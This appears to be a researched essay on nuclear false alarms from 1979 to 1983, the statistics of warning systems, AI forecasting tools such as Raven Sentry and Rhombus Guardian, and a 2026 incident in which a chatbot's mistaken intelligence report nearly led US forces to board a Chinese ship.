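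Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown might not have counted a preliminary warning as a higher alert, but his account contradicts the one about the bomber crews. He wrote within two weeks of the event and could question the commanders, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

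### A chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, at 2.26 a.m., a faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then 200.

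SAC telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed nothing because the chip had corrupted only the outgoing messages. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen then showed 2,020 missiles, six minutes after the first false display. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

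Officers doubted the warning almost immediately. No sensor had detected a missile, the screens showed conflicting information, and the numbers made no sense as an attack. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the procedures for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

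On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. A software change meant to catch the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown now told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". He also wanted to keep repeated false alarms from leading people to ignore a real one, as had happened in Israel in 1973.

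A story often told about November 1979 may actually describe the false alarm of 3 June 1980, because the hour and the missile counts in it resemble those of that night. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

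After the June alarms, NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped sending line checks in the format of a real warning. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The record supports the senators on the weapons themselves, since no bomber left its parking place.

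### Petrov and the sunlit clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. An alarm sounded, and the computer showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, trace the 1983 alarm to sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the Soviet satellite and an American missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor, which would have registered it as the heat of rocket engines. This is a reconstruction, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently using another satellite from the next year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

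Ground radars could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. The radars therefore could not check a satellite warning during the first half of a missile's flight, and Petrov had to make his judgement in that time. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later detected no missiles. The published accounts mention no Soviet forces going on alert.

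Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov, famous as the man who saved the world, prevented a war. In Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), Podvig says that "nobody would've pressed the button". The alarm went automatically to higher command centres. Even if commanders there had believed it, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command that only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have given the launch order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In 2000 Podvig and his co-authors had been less sure, calling the incident "all but disastrous" and the launch arrangements unclear. By his later account, an immediate launch was unlikely, though a preliminary command in the tense autumn of 1983 would have carried its own dangers.

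The satellite data were wrong in 1983, and Petrov suspected an error because they showed only a few missiles, whereas he had been trained to expect a massive attack. That reasoning would have failed in November 1979, because the simulation showed a massive attack. The 1979 alarm was recognized as false because the satellite data showed no launches.

### Could the other side see the alerts?

An alert can frighten an adversary only if the adversary notices it. Within five days of the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that a false signal of this kind was "fraught with a tremendous danger" (*Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, 1979). American newspapers had carried the story by then, and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already detected the fighters or the command aircraft.

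American officials disagreed about Brezhnev's complaint. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, dismissed it in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, asked in a State Department (1979) memorandum whether Americans would not worry if a dozen Soviet aircraft took off in a similar alert. Brezhnev could have been worried and also seen a chance to embarrass Washington. Whatever his motives, a complaint made days later is not evidence that Soviet forces reacted during the alarm.

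In June 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a "chain reaction". An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. The American bombers stayed on the ground, so Soviet observers would have had to notice their running engines within half an hour. If the bombers had taken off, they would have been easier to detect and harder to explain. In the Petrov incident, there was apparently no Soviet alert for the Americans to see.

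The timing was also lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a false alarm could have been much more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet exercise launched four missiles from submarines, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers would have had real sensor data that seemed to confirm the false display.

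### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming missiles land. American officials usually call their version launch under attack. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted it in 1979 because planners feared that a Soviet strike could destroy American missiles in their silos and leave the country unable to retaliate.

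If an alarm is false, leaders will know after half an hour, when no missiles have landed. Launch on warning forces them to decide before then. Officers need part of that half hour to detect the attack, assess it and reach the president, and more time to carry out a launch order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated that this would leave the president at most ten minutes to decide, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. A missile launched from a submarine would leave even less time. In October 1979, a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a missile launched off Oregon. The alarm made Odom wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

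The consequences of a mistake depend on the weapon. SAC could start its bombers' engines on poor evidence because it could also switch them off. A president who orders a missile launch cannot take the order back if the warning turns out to be false, as Lewis explains in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

According to a 2019 Carnegie Endowment proposal, a rushed president could fail to respond to a real attack or retaliate against a false one. The proposal recommends letting the president order a delayed response instead. The Congressional Research Service notes that waiting was possible even during the Cold War, since bombers could leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive an attack.

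### Why most warnings are false

Because attacks are so rare, even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without one it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over 100,000 days, or about 270 years, there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms. A warning would therefore mean an attack only about 1 per cent of the time:

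$$\frac{0.00001\times 0.99}{0.00001\times 0.99+0.99999\times 0.001}\approx 0.01$$

The American system raised alarms more often than this. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days. Only four alarms went on to the next level, the threat assessment conference. If only those four count as warnings, the chance of a false alarm on any given day was about 1 in 140, and roughly 1 warning in 700 would have meant an attack.

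A second detector of the same quality can screen out nearly all false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and both detectors would catch about 98 of them. The first would also raise 10,000 false alarms, but the second would repeat only about 10 of those by chance. So 98 of the 108 double warnings, or about 91 per cent, would be real. However, requiring both detectors to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1 to 2 per cent.

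The benefit shrinks quickly if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | Chance that a double warning means an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 9 in 10 | 1% |

Satellites and radars have largely independent errors because satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects. Two satellites of the same kind can also check each other if they look from different angles, since sunlight reflected off a cloud is unlikely to mislead both. Two screens that take their figures from one computer provide almost no independent check. In June 1980, a faulty chip put random twos into the missile counts, and different command posts saw different numbers, which helped officers spot the error. If the chip had sent the same false number everywhere, they would not have had that clue.

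These results also depend on the starting figure of 1 in 100,000, which an escalation forecast could change. If one detector raises an alarm in peacetime and a second, which should also have seen the attack, detects nothing, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the officers have just read Starfire's forecast from Johnson's scenario, which gives an 82 per cent chance of a strike within 96 hours, or about 35 per cent a day if the risk is spread evenly. Officers who believed it would put the chance of an attack at 84 per cent, even though the second detector had detected nothing. The figure would fall to 5 per cent if that detector missed only 1 attack in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. An inflated forecast can therefore weaken the kind of check that ended the 1979 alarm, unless the second detector is extremely reliable.

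### AI in missile warning

American warning systems already partly automate the detection and tracking of possible launches, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes attempts to add AI. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. These development projects do not show how well AI would perform during an alarm.

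Agahi also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier launches, or recognise a faulty sensor. The incidents give mixed support for this. Software could have caught the chip failure by comparing NORAD's messages with the sensor data, but that needs only ordinary error checking, which NORAD added afterwards. A model might have rejected the sunlit clouds if its developers had had examples of such reflections, but the satellite system was new in 1983, and the Soviet Union built up its records of natural phenomena only later.

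The simulated attack of 1979 would be harder for an AI model to identify as a false alarm. Nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the model partly on simulated ones. If a simulation then leaked into the live data, the model might classify it as an attack with high confidence.

Asking several models would not necessarily help. If three models analyse the same satellite feed, reflected sunlight could mislead all of them. Even with separate feeds, models trained on the same simulations could make the same mistakes about what an attack looks like. Their agreement would then belong near the bottom of the table, although a commander might mistake it for three independent confirmations. Developers would therefore need to measure how often the models make the same errors, as well as how accurate each one is.

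In 1980 officers could compare NORAD's processed figures with readings directly from the sensors. They would lose that check if a future system combined all the data and showed them only a single score. Hart and Goldwater advised keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who direct the response. A decision-support system that estimates the threat and recommends a response would combine the two tasks again, even if a person still had to approve any launch.

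AI could give people more time to think by rejecting false tracks before they cause an alarm, or by assembling the evidence sooner. But faster analysis would have saved little time in November 1979, because officers noticed the discrepancy within a minute and spent most of the remaining time consulting one another. Faster analysis could even shorten deliberation if commanders came to expect an answer in seconds and treated further checking as delay.

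## AI forecasts of attack in Afghanistan, Ukraine and South Asia

American intelligence officers used an AI system called Raven Sentry to forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan before US forces left in 2021. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who had served on the intelligence staff there, described it in the US Army journal *Parameters* in 2024. The system used unclassified material, including records of past attacks, news and social media reports, commercial satellite images and weather data. Attacks were more likely, for example, in dry weather above 4°C with little moonlight. Analysts received the warnings and could check them against other intelligence.

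By October 2020, according to Spahr, Raven Sentry was about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. Its accuracy was about 70 per cent, meaning that when it gave an attack a high probability, such as 80 to 90 per cent, an attack followed about 70 per cent of the time. This measure leaves out attacks that came without a warning. A system that issued ten warnings, seven of them correct, would score 70 per cent even if it missed another hundred attacks.

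Insurgent attacks in Afghanistan were unusually well suited to forecasting because they were frequent, tended to follow patterns, and left traces in ordinary life. Stanley McChrystal, who once commanded US forces there, recalled in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023) that his staff could track the Taliban through the price of fruit. Farmers sent grapes and pomegranates to Pakistan for refrigeration, and bribes at each checkpoint on the road raised the price.

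### When a warned town stays quiet

If the system's high forecasts averaged 85 per cent and attacks followed 70 per cent of them, there were about 15 fewer attacks than predicted for every 100 forecasts. The system may have been overconfident. But if commanders reinforced the towns it named, the insurgents may have seen the troops and stayed away, in which case the forecasts were right and the warnings prevented attacks. Reinforcement could also have attracted attacks, because convoys travelling to a town are targets too, and the score is consistent with all of these explanations.

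| Attacks per 100 warnings if nobody reinforced | Effect of reinforcing | Attacks observed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Attracts 10 more | 70 |
| 70 | None | 70 |
| 85 | Prevents 15 | 70 |
| 100 | Prevents 30 | 70 |

An experiment could distinguish between the rows. Suppose the system flags 200 towns, and a coin toss decides which 100 warnings reach the commanders. If insurgents attack 70 of the warned towns and 85 of the others, the warnings prevented about 15 attacks. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 trials. If insurgents attack 70 towns in each group, reinforcing the towns had no effect and the system overestimated the risk.

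Few commanders would agree to leave 100 towns unwarned. Withholding a new system's forecasts for a few months is easier to defend, because nobody yet knows whether they are accurate. Analysts record the forecasts without passing them on, then compare them with what happened.

Analysts could also match reinforced towns with towns that had the same forecast, population and history of attacks but couldn't be reinforced because, for example, the helicopters were busy or the road was closed. The comparison will mislead them if commanders sent scarce troops to the towns they privately thought were in most danger. The reinforced towns would then suffer more attacks, and the troops would look useless or even harmful. A fixed rule avoids much of this problem. If commanders reinforce every town with a forecast of 80 per cent or more, towns at 79 and 81 per cent should be nearly alike except for the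 troops.

Insurgents can still distort comparisons between towns by changing targets. Suppose 100 towns receive fresh troops and 100 don't, and insurgents would have attacked 70 in each group, but they move 15 attacks from the first group to the second. The counts become 55 and 85, so the warnings seem to have prevented 30 attacks when they prevented none. Captured orders or prisoners' accounts could help by showing that insurgents had called off a planned attack on a particular town.

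None of these comparisons is possible in a nuclear crisis. No government would decide at random whether to tell its leader that an attack may be coming. There is no second Taiwan Strait with the same forecast and no alert, and a system might run silently for ten years without a single comparable crisis occurring. A good calibration record would not settle whether forecasts affect the outcome either, because a forecast that brings about its own outcome can be perfectly calibrated.

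### Rhombus Power's forecast of the 2022 invasion

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, cite two successes as evidence of what AI could do for geopolitical forecasting. These are Raven Sentry and a forecast by Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They rely on press reports for both. The two successes may not be independent, because Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, a promotional page by a consultant to Rhombus, says that Rhombus built Raven Sentry.

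The main account of the Ukraine forecast is Bajak's (2024) Associated Press report, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. Bajak states as fact that Rhombus predicted the invasion four months ahead "with 80% certainty" for an American government client, but he does not name the client or say who confirmed this. He attributes to the company the claim that it alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. Rhombus won't name those customers.

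The company is also the source for how the forecast was made. Its founder and chief executive, Anshu Roy, told The National that its Guardian software detected unusual activity at several strategic locations in late 2021, then identified important people there and examined what they were buying. Roy said they were doing what people do when "preparing for the long haul". Such preparations would help distinguish an invasion force from troops on a short exercise, but a long deployment meant to pressure Ukraine would also need supplies.

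The forecast was correct, but a single correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an official thinks Guardian is equally likely to be well calibrated or alarmist. If it is well calibrated, the events it rates at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time, and if it is alarmist, they happen only 40 per cent of the time. The invasion was twice as likely in the first case, so the official should now favour that case by two to one, which leaves a one-in-three chance that Guardian is alarmist.

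It is weaker still if people hear only about the correct forecasts. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) describes a test from 25 February in which four chatbots predicted when an attack on Iran would come. Grok correctly chose 28 February. ChatGPT chose 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March. Together, their answers covered 7 of the 11 days from 26 February to 8 March. If the strikes had come on a random day in that period, there would have been a 64 per cent chance that one chatbot was right and could have made the headline.

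To judge Guardian, a buyer would need all the forecasts it issued in those years, including any for wars that did not happen. The most useful would be its forecast for the spring of 2021, when Russia also massed troops near Ukraine but did not invade. If Guardian gave 80 per cent then as well, it was probably reacting to troops near a border, whereas a rise from 10 per cent in April to 80 in October would show that it could distinguish between the two build-ups.

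The published accounts do not cover what the client did with the forecast, so nobody can trace its effect on events. The forecast may not have added much, because American intelligence chiefs were also warning President Biden of a Russian invasion in October 2021, about four months before it happened.

### The offer to Taiwan

Roy has also been promoting predictive AI for Taiwan. In Hudson Institute's *The Digital Front Line* (2025), a panel discussion in Washington, the host says Roy works very closely with Taiwan's National Security Council, vice president's office and defence ministry. Roy proposed predicting threats by combining "explainable AI" with the kind of commercial data that advertisers use to target people. He called this potentially the most asymmetric weapon a country like Taiwan could acquire. He also said the company was applying its methods with the US Air Force and called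 them "well-proven", but he gave no error rates.

He argues that Taiwan needs to anticipate an attack early enough to rally support and deter China. If China then did not attack, a seller of the forecasting system could claim success whether the system was excellent or alarmist.

A warning system also puts pressure on the people it warns. McChrystal, who now advises Rhombus, told The National that clear indicators leave decision-makers in a more difficult position "because they can't dodge it". He was describing an advantage, since leaders do ignore good warnings, as Israel's did in 1973. But the same pressure will also make it harder for leaders to wait when a warning is wrong.

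### Public warnings before the invasion

The US government's own warnings about Ukraine are better documented, and the first seemed to have prevented a war. In April 2021 American intelligence suggested that President Putin might use a speech on the 21st to argue for military action. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026) recounts that Biden, alarmed by the briefing, called Putin a week before the speech, urged him to de-escalate and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected. The next day the Russian army announced the end of its border exercises, and when the two presidents met in Geneva in June, Putin hardly mentioned Ukraine.

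That summer, an evaluator would have had good reason to call the warning a success. It looked like a case of Handel's self-negating prophecy, in which a warning prompts action that stops the attack. But the Taipei Times concludes that Putin was quiet in Geneva because he had already decided on a non-diplomatic solution. This explanation fits Russia's later invasion, but the invasion also made it easy to believe that Putin had made up his mind long before. He could instead have welcomed the summit, been disappointed by what followed and decided in the autumn.

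In late 2021, American officials began warning the public that Russia might invade Ukraine. In December they told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces attacked six days later. These warnings are a better test of forecasting than Guardian's, because officials published them before the invasion. The same agencies wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

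The warnings denied Putin strategic surprise and gave allies time to prepare sanctions, but he invaded anyway. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, and Putin apparently expected a quick victory, so losing surprise did not make the invasion look hopeless. A forecast can prevent an attack only if someone responds to it in a way that matters to the attacker.

There is little sign that the warnings provoked the invasion either. Russia had no reason to think that Ukraine or the United States was about to attack it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic, and ordered general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. Russia therefore saw nothing like the Egyptian divisions that entered Sinai in 1967. Ukraine's restraint left its army less time to prepare.

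### Did analysis calm a crisis between India and Pakistan?

A forecast can also lower tension by showing that an adversary is doing nothing unusual. Recent academic work on AI in nuclear crises cites reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India. This supposedly reduced the risk of mistaking routine movements for nuclear preparations.

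It is easy to see how this could work. Suppose officials fear a 20 per cent chance that Pakistan is readying nuclear weapons. Real preparations would produce visible signs at the bases 90 per cent of the time, and routine activity would produce similar signs 10 per cent of the time. If the software compares the bases with their normal pattern and finds no such signs, the chance falls to about 3 per cent:

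$$\frac{0.2\times 0.1}{0.2\times 0.1+0.8\times 0.9}\approx 0.03$$

If Pakistan could hide its preparations half the time, the chance would fall only to 12 per cent. A quiet base is therefore less reassuring the better an adversary can hide its preparations, and analysts cannot judge that ability from satellite images alone.

The evidence for the South Asian case is thin. The circulating claim does not identify the tool, the government that used it, or any decision it changed. The crisis was probably the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, it started after an armed group killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April, and the two countries struck each other's military bases between 6 and 10 May. The host of the Hudson event mentioned India and Pakistan in a question to Roy,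 which might suggest that Rhombus was involved. But the automatic transcript is garbled there, and Roy's answer did not address the subject.

An article in The Jerusalem Post calls the crisis a watershed in the use of AI between nuclear-armed powers, and argues that AI in command-and-control systems has become central to strategic superiority and deterrence. If one side adopts such systems to gain an advantage, the other may worry more about losing its forces.

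Other reasons why the fighting stopped are better documented. President Trump announced on 10 May that American mediation had secured a ceasefire, and both sides confirmed the ceasefire that afternoon. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* finds that India and Pakistan both tried to calibrate their escalation, although each sometimes surprised the other. It also finds less overt nuclear signalling than in many of their earlier crises, so analysts may have had fewer alarming signs to explain away.

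Confirming the story would require evidence that an official was considering a dangerous step, saw the analysis and decided against it. It would also matter which government the official served, because an American agency could have reassured the mediators in Washington without changing what Indian commanders believed. For now, this is a plausible but unconfirmed case of a forecast calming a crisis.

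### What past crises reveal about reactions

*What Is Escalation* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) looked for patterns in written accounts of 475 international crises since 1918. Experts and a language model labelled the actions in each account, and each sentence that described an event counted as one step, for a total of 7,126. A machine-learning model then predicted how many steps remained before a crisis ended, based on 140 kinds of behaviour and detail and how recently each had appeared. The tests used only crises left out of the model's training data.

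Crises tended to last longer after mobilisations, ultimatums and weapons tests, and to be nearly over after retreats, mediation and even battles. For the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the model's first estimate was ten more steps. The estimate fell as the two sides withdrew forces and used mediators, then rose when an American U-2 spy plane was shot down.

Douglass and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations and cannot show what an action causes, so the result for mobilisation does not confirm that alerts feed a spiral. Mobilising might prolong a crisis, or it might come early in any serious one. They found no support for either the classic spiral model or the classic deterrence model, in which firm threats make an opponent back down.

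The study also predicts only how much longer a crisis will last, while a commander wants to know what a state will do next. A step is a sentence in a summary, so it might cover an hour or a month. The people who wrote the summaries knew how each crisis had ended, and a commander in the middle of a crisis has no such summary.

Forecasts of where war will break out can look impressive simply because wars tend to recur in the same countries. The National reports that about 90 per cent of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one ending in the same country. A forecaster who named every country with a recent war would therefore predict about nine in ten outbreaks without any AI, but would miss a first war over Taiwan.

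In an April 2025 report, Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. AI models have become far more capable since then, but few new crises have occurred for them to learn from. The report's ideal training set would cover tens of thousands of conflicts and episodes of instability. The project that Douglass and colleagues drew on has documented 496 international crises in roughly a century, or about five a year. At that rate, 10,000 crises would take 2,000 years to accumulate. Smaller episodes, such as riots and coups, would fill a dataset much sooner, but they may reveal little about how a nuclear power responds to an alert.

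Forecasts can remain very uncertain even with a good record of how conflicts grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulated how civil wars intensify from year to year and found that the same conflict could have a wide range of outcomes, and that a small country could end up with a larger war than a populous one.

Language models might partly make up for the shortage of past cases by reasoning about a new situation instead of counting similar ones. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined what several models wrote about the war with Iran as it unfolded. After the Israeli and American strikes of 28 February, some wrote that the fighting of June 2025 was a poor guide because the strategic situation had changed. A similar willingness to set aside the last crisis could have helped Israel's analysts in 1973. These models also gave less weight to angry political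 speeches than to what Iran's leaders needed to survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that indiscriminate bombing by Iran would almost guarantee a catastrophic American escalation. But sensible reasoning can still lead to a wrong forecast, and the war's leaders were not relying on the models' answers.

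## The AI-written report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an intelligence analyst had relied on a chatbot. The analyst reported that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, but the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

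### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in Asia and the Pacific, and asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's report that the chatbot "fused together" public information and secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Its answer was that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons work.

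Combining sources like this can produce a false conclusion from true facts. For example, a manifest might list vacuum pumps, which both ordinary factories and uranium enrichment plants use, and an intercepted call might show that the shipping company once carried goods for a weapons laboratory. An officer who checked either fact would find it correct, but the report could still wrongly infer from them that the pumps were meant for enrichment. A chatbot can write a bad inference as fluently as it copies a line from the manifest. Secrecy makes the inference harder to check, because many people who would recognise an ordinary pump lack permission to read the intercept.

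The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other" and says commanders treated it as accurate. They planned an interception, aircraft took off, and an armed party prepared to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that its main claim came from a chatbot's mistake. They called the operation off, and the ship continued its voyage.

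Some of these details are better supported than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the paragraphs in which CNN attributes them.

| Detail | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
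| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The four people may not be independent witnesses, since colleagues hear about such episodes from one another. Other outlets' articles add little confirmation because they mostly repeat CNN's, and some introduced errors. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the problem, whereas CNN credits officials who examined the analyst's work. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报) says in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026) that the parts were going to Iran. But CNN did not specify the ship's destination, according to the AFP news agency's report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A reader who saw Iran named as the destination in several newspapers might take it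 as established, just as KGB analysts could mistake a repeated news story for new intelligence.

### How the format hid the source

Officers who receive a standard intelligence report rarely have time to redo the analysis, so they rely partly on how good such reports have been in the past. Before language models, producing a report took training and effort, and an analyst writing out the evidence for each claim might have noticed a claim that had none. A chatbot lets an analyst skip that work and still produce a finished report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, which would have hidden where it came from.

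A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the harm this can do. Commanders receive 100 reports of illegal cargo. Analysts have checked 75 of them against the original records, and 60 of those are right. The other 25 are unchecked chatbot answers, and only 5 of those are right. If all 100 look alike, each appears to have a 65 per cent chance of being right, and commanders who act on every report will board 35 innocent ships. If the unchecked reports are labelled, commanders can send them back for checking and act only on the other 75. They will then board 15 innocent ships, though they will be slower to act in the 5 cases where the chatbot was right.

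More accurate models would not necessarily reduce the number of false reports, because analysts may ask them far more questions. A staff that reads 500 manifests and misreads one in 50 will produce 10 false reports. A chatbot that reads 10,000 manifests and misreads one in 200 will produce 50.

CNN's sources described similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), they also warned that pressure for faster intelligence could lead analysts to accept a machine's conclusions without enough checking. Defense One (2026) cites research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but Schuler notes that its organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with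 no single standard for verifying AI output. The commanders who planned the boarding evidently did not know that the central claim came from a chatbot.

AI may be getting too much of the blame. Global Times mentions Chinese internet users who thought the American military was using AI to excuse old weaknesses in its intelligence. It points out that the United States invaded Iraq because of false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction and mistakenly bombed a medicine factory in Sudan, both before chatbots existed. In 2026, an analyst chose to trust the chatbot, and commanders chose to trust the analyst. But several agencies spent many months assembling the mistaken case against Iraq, while one analyst with a chatbot was apparently enough to set an armed operation in motion in 2026.

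### The check that worked

Officials found the mistake by examining how the analyst had produced the report. Checking only its style or internal consistency would probably have missed the error, because a chatbot can write a false claim that reads smoothly and fits the surrounding text. American officers had similarly gone back to the sensor data during the false missile alarm of June 1980.

It is unclear what prompted the officials to look. If every armed boarding requires such a review, the safeguard worked, though late. If one officer happened to become suspicious, the outcome depended on luck, and the next false report might go undetected.

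The officials probably had much more time than the missile-warning officers did. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so American forces could have followed it while somebody reread the manifest, or sought an inspection at its next port. They would have had less time if the ship was about to reach a port or waters where they could not board it, but its destination is not public. Unless there was such a deadline, nothing about the ship required aircraft to take off before someone had checked the evidence. Officials checked it in time to prevent the boarding, but after visible preparations had begun.

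### What remains unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the chatbot's error is hard to judge. If the hold contained industrial pumps, the chatbot presented a possible use for them as the actual one. If it contained rice, the nuclear components were a hallucination, meaning a confident statement by a language model that its data do not support.

The analyst's question could also have contributed. Asking whether any of the cargo could serve a nuclear weapons programme invites the answer yes for many kinds of machinery. KGB headquarters had shaped its officers' reports on RYaN in much the same way. Each possible cause would need a different remedy. A better model might invent less, but an analyst who asks a leading question could still mistake a possible use for evidence.

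The public also does not know which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial product or one built for the government. People familiar with the military's systems told CNN that it was probably a commercial model under another name, according to Global Times. Because the chatbot drew on secret signals intelligence, it probably ran on a secure network, unless the analyst broke the rules by entering secret material into a public one. Without the model's name and a record of the exchange, nobody outside the government can repeat the query to see whether the error is rare or common.

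There is no report that China noticed anything at the time. A few more American aircraft might not have stood out during a war, and the boarding party never reached the ship. Chinese officials may have learned of the episode from CNN months later.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN a comment. Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the senators asked the two officials to give inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, unrestricted access to examine the incident. They also wanted investigators to find out whether other serious AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed.

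The three hold senior positions on the Senate committees that oversee intelligence and defence, so they may be able to learn more than journalists can. But their letter cites public reports and adds no operational details, so it does not independently confirm CNN's account. The letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a deadly American strike in Minab, Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had already quoted people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error instead. Both stories depend on unnamed sources, so an investigation could also change the account of AI's role in the ship incident.

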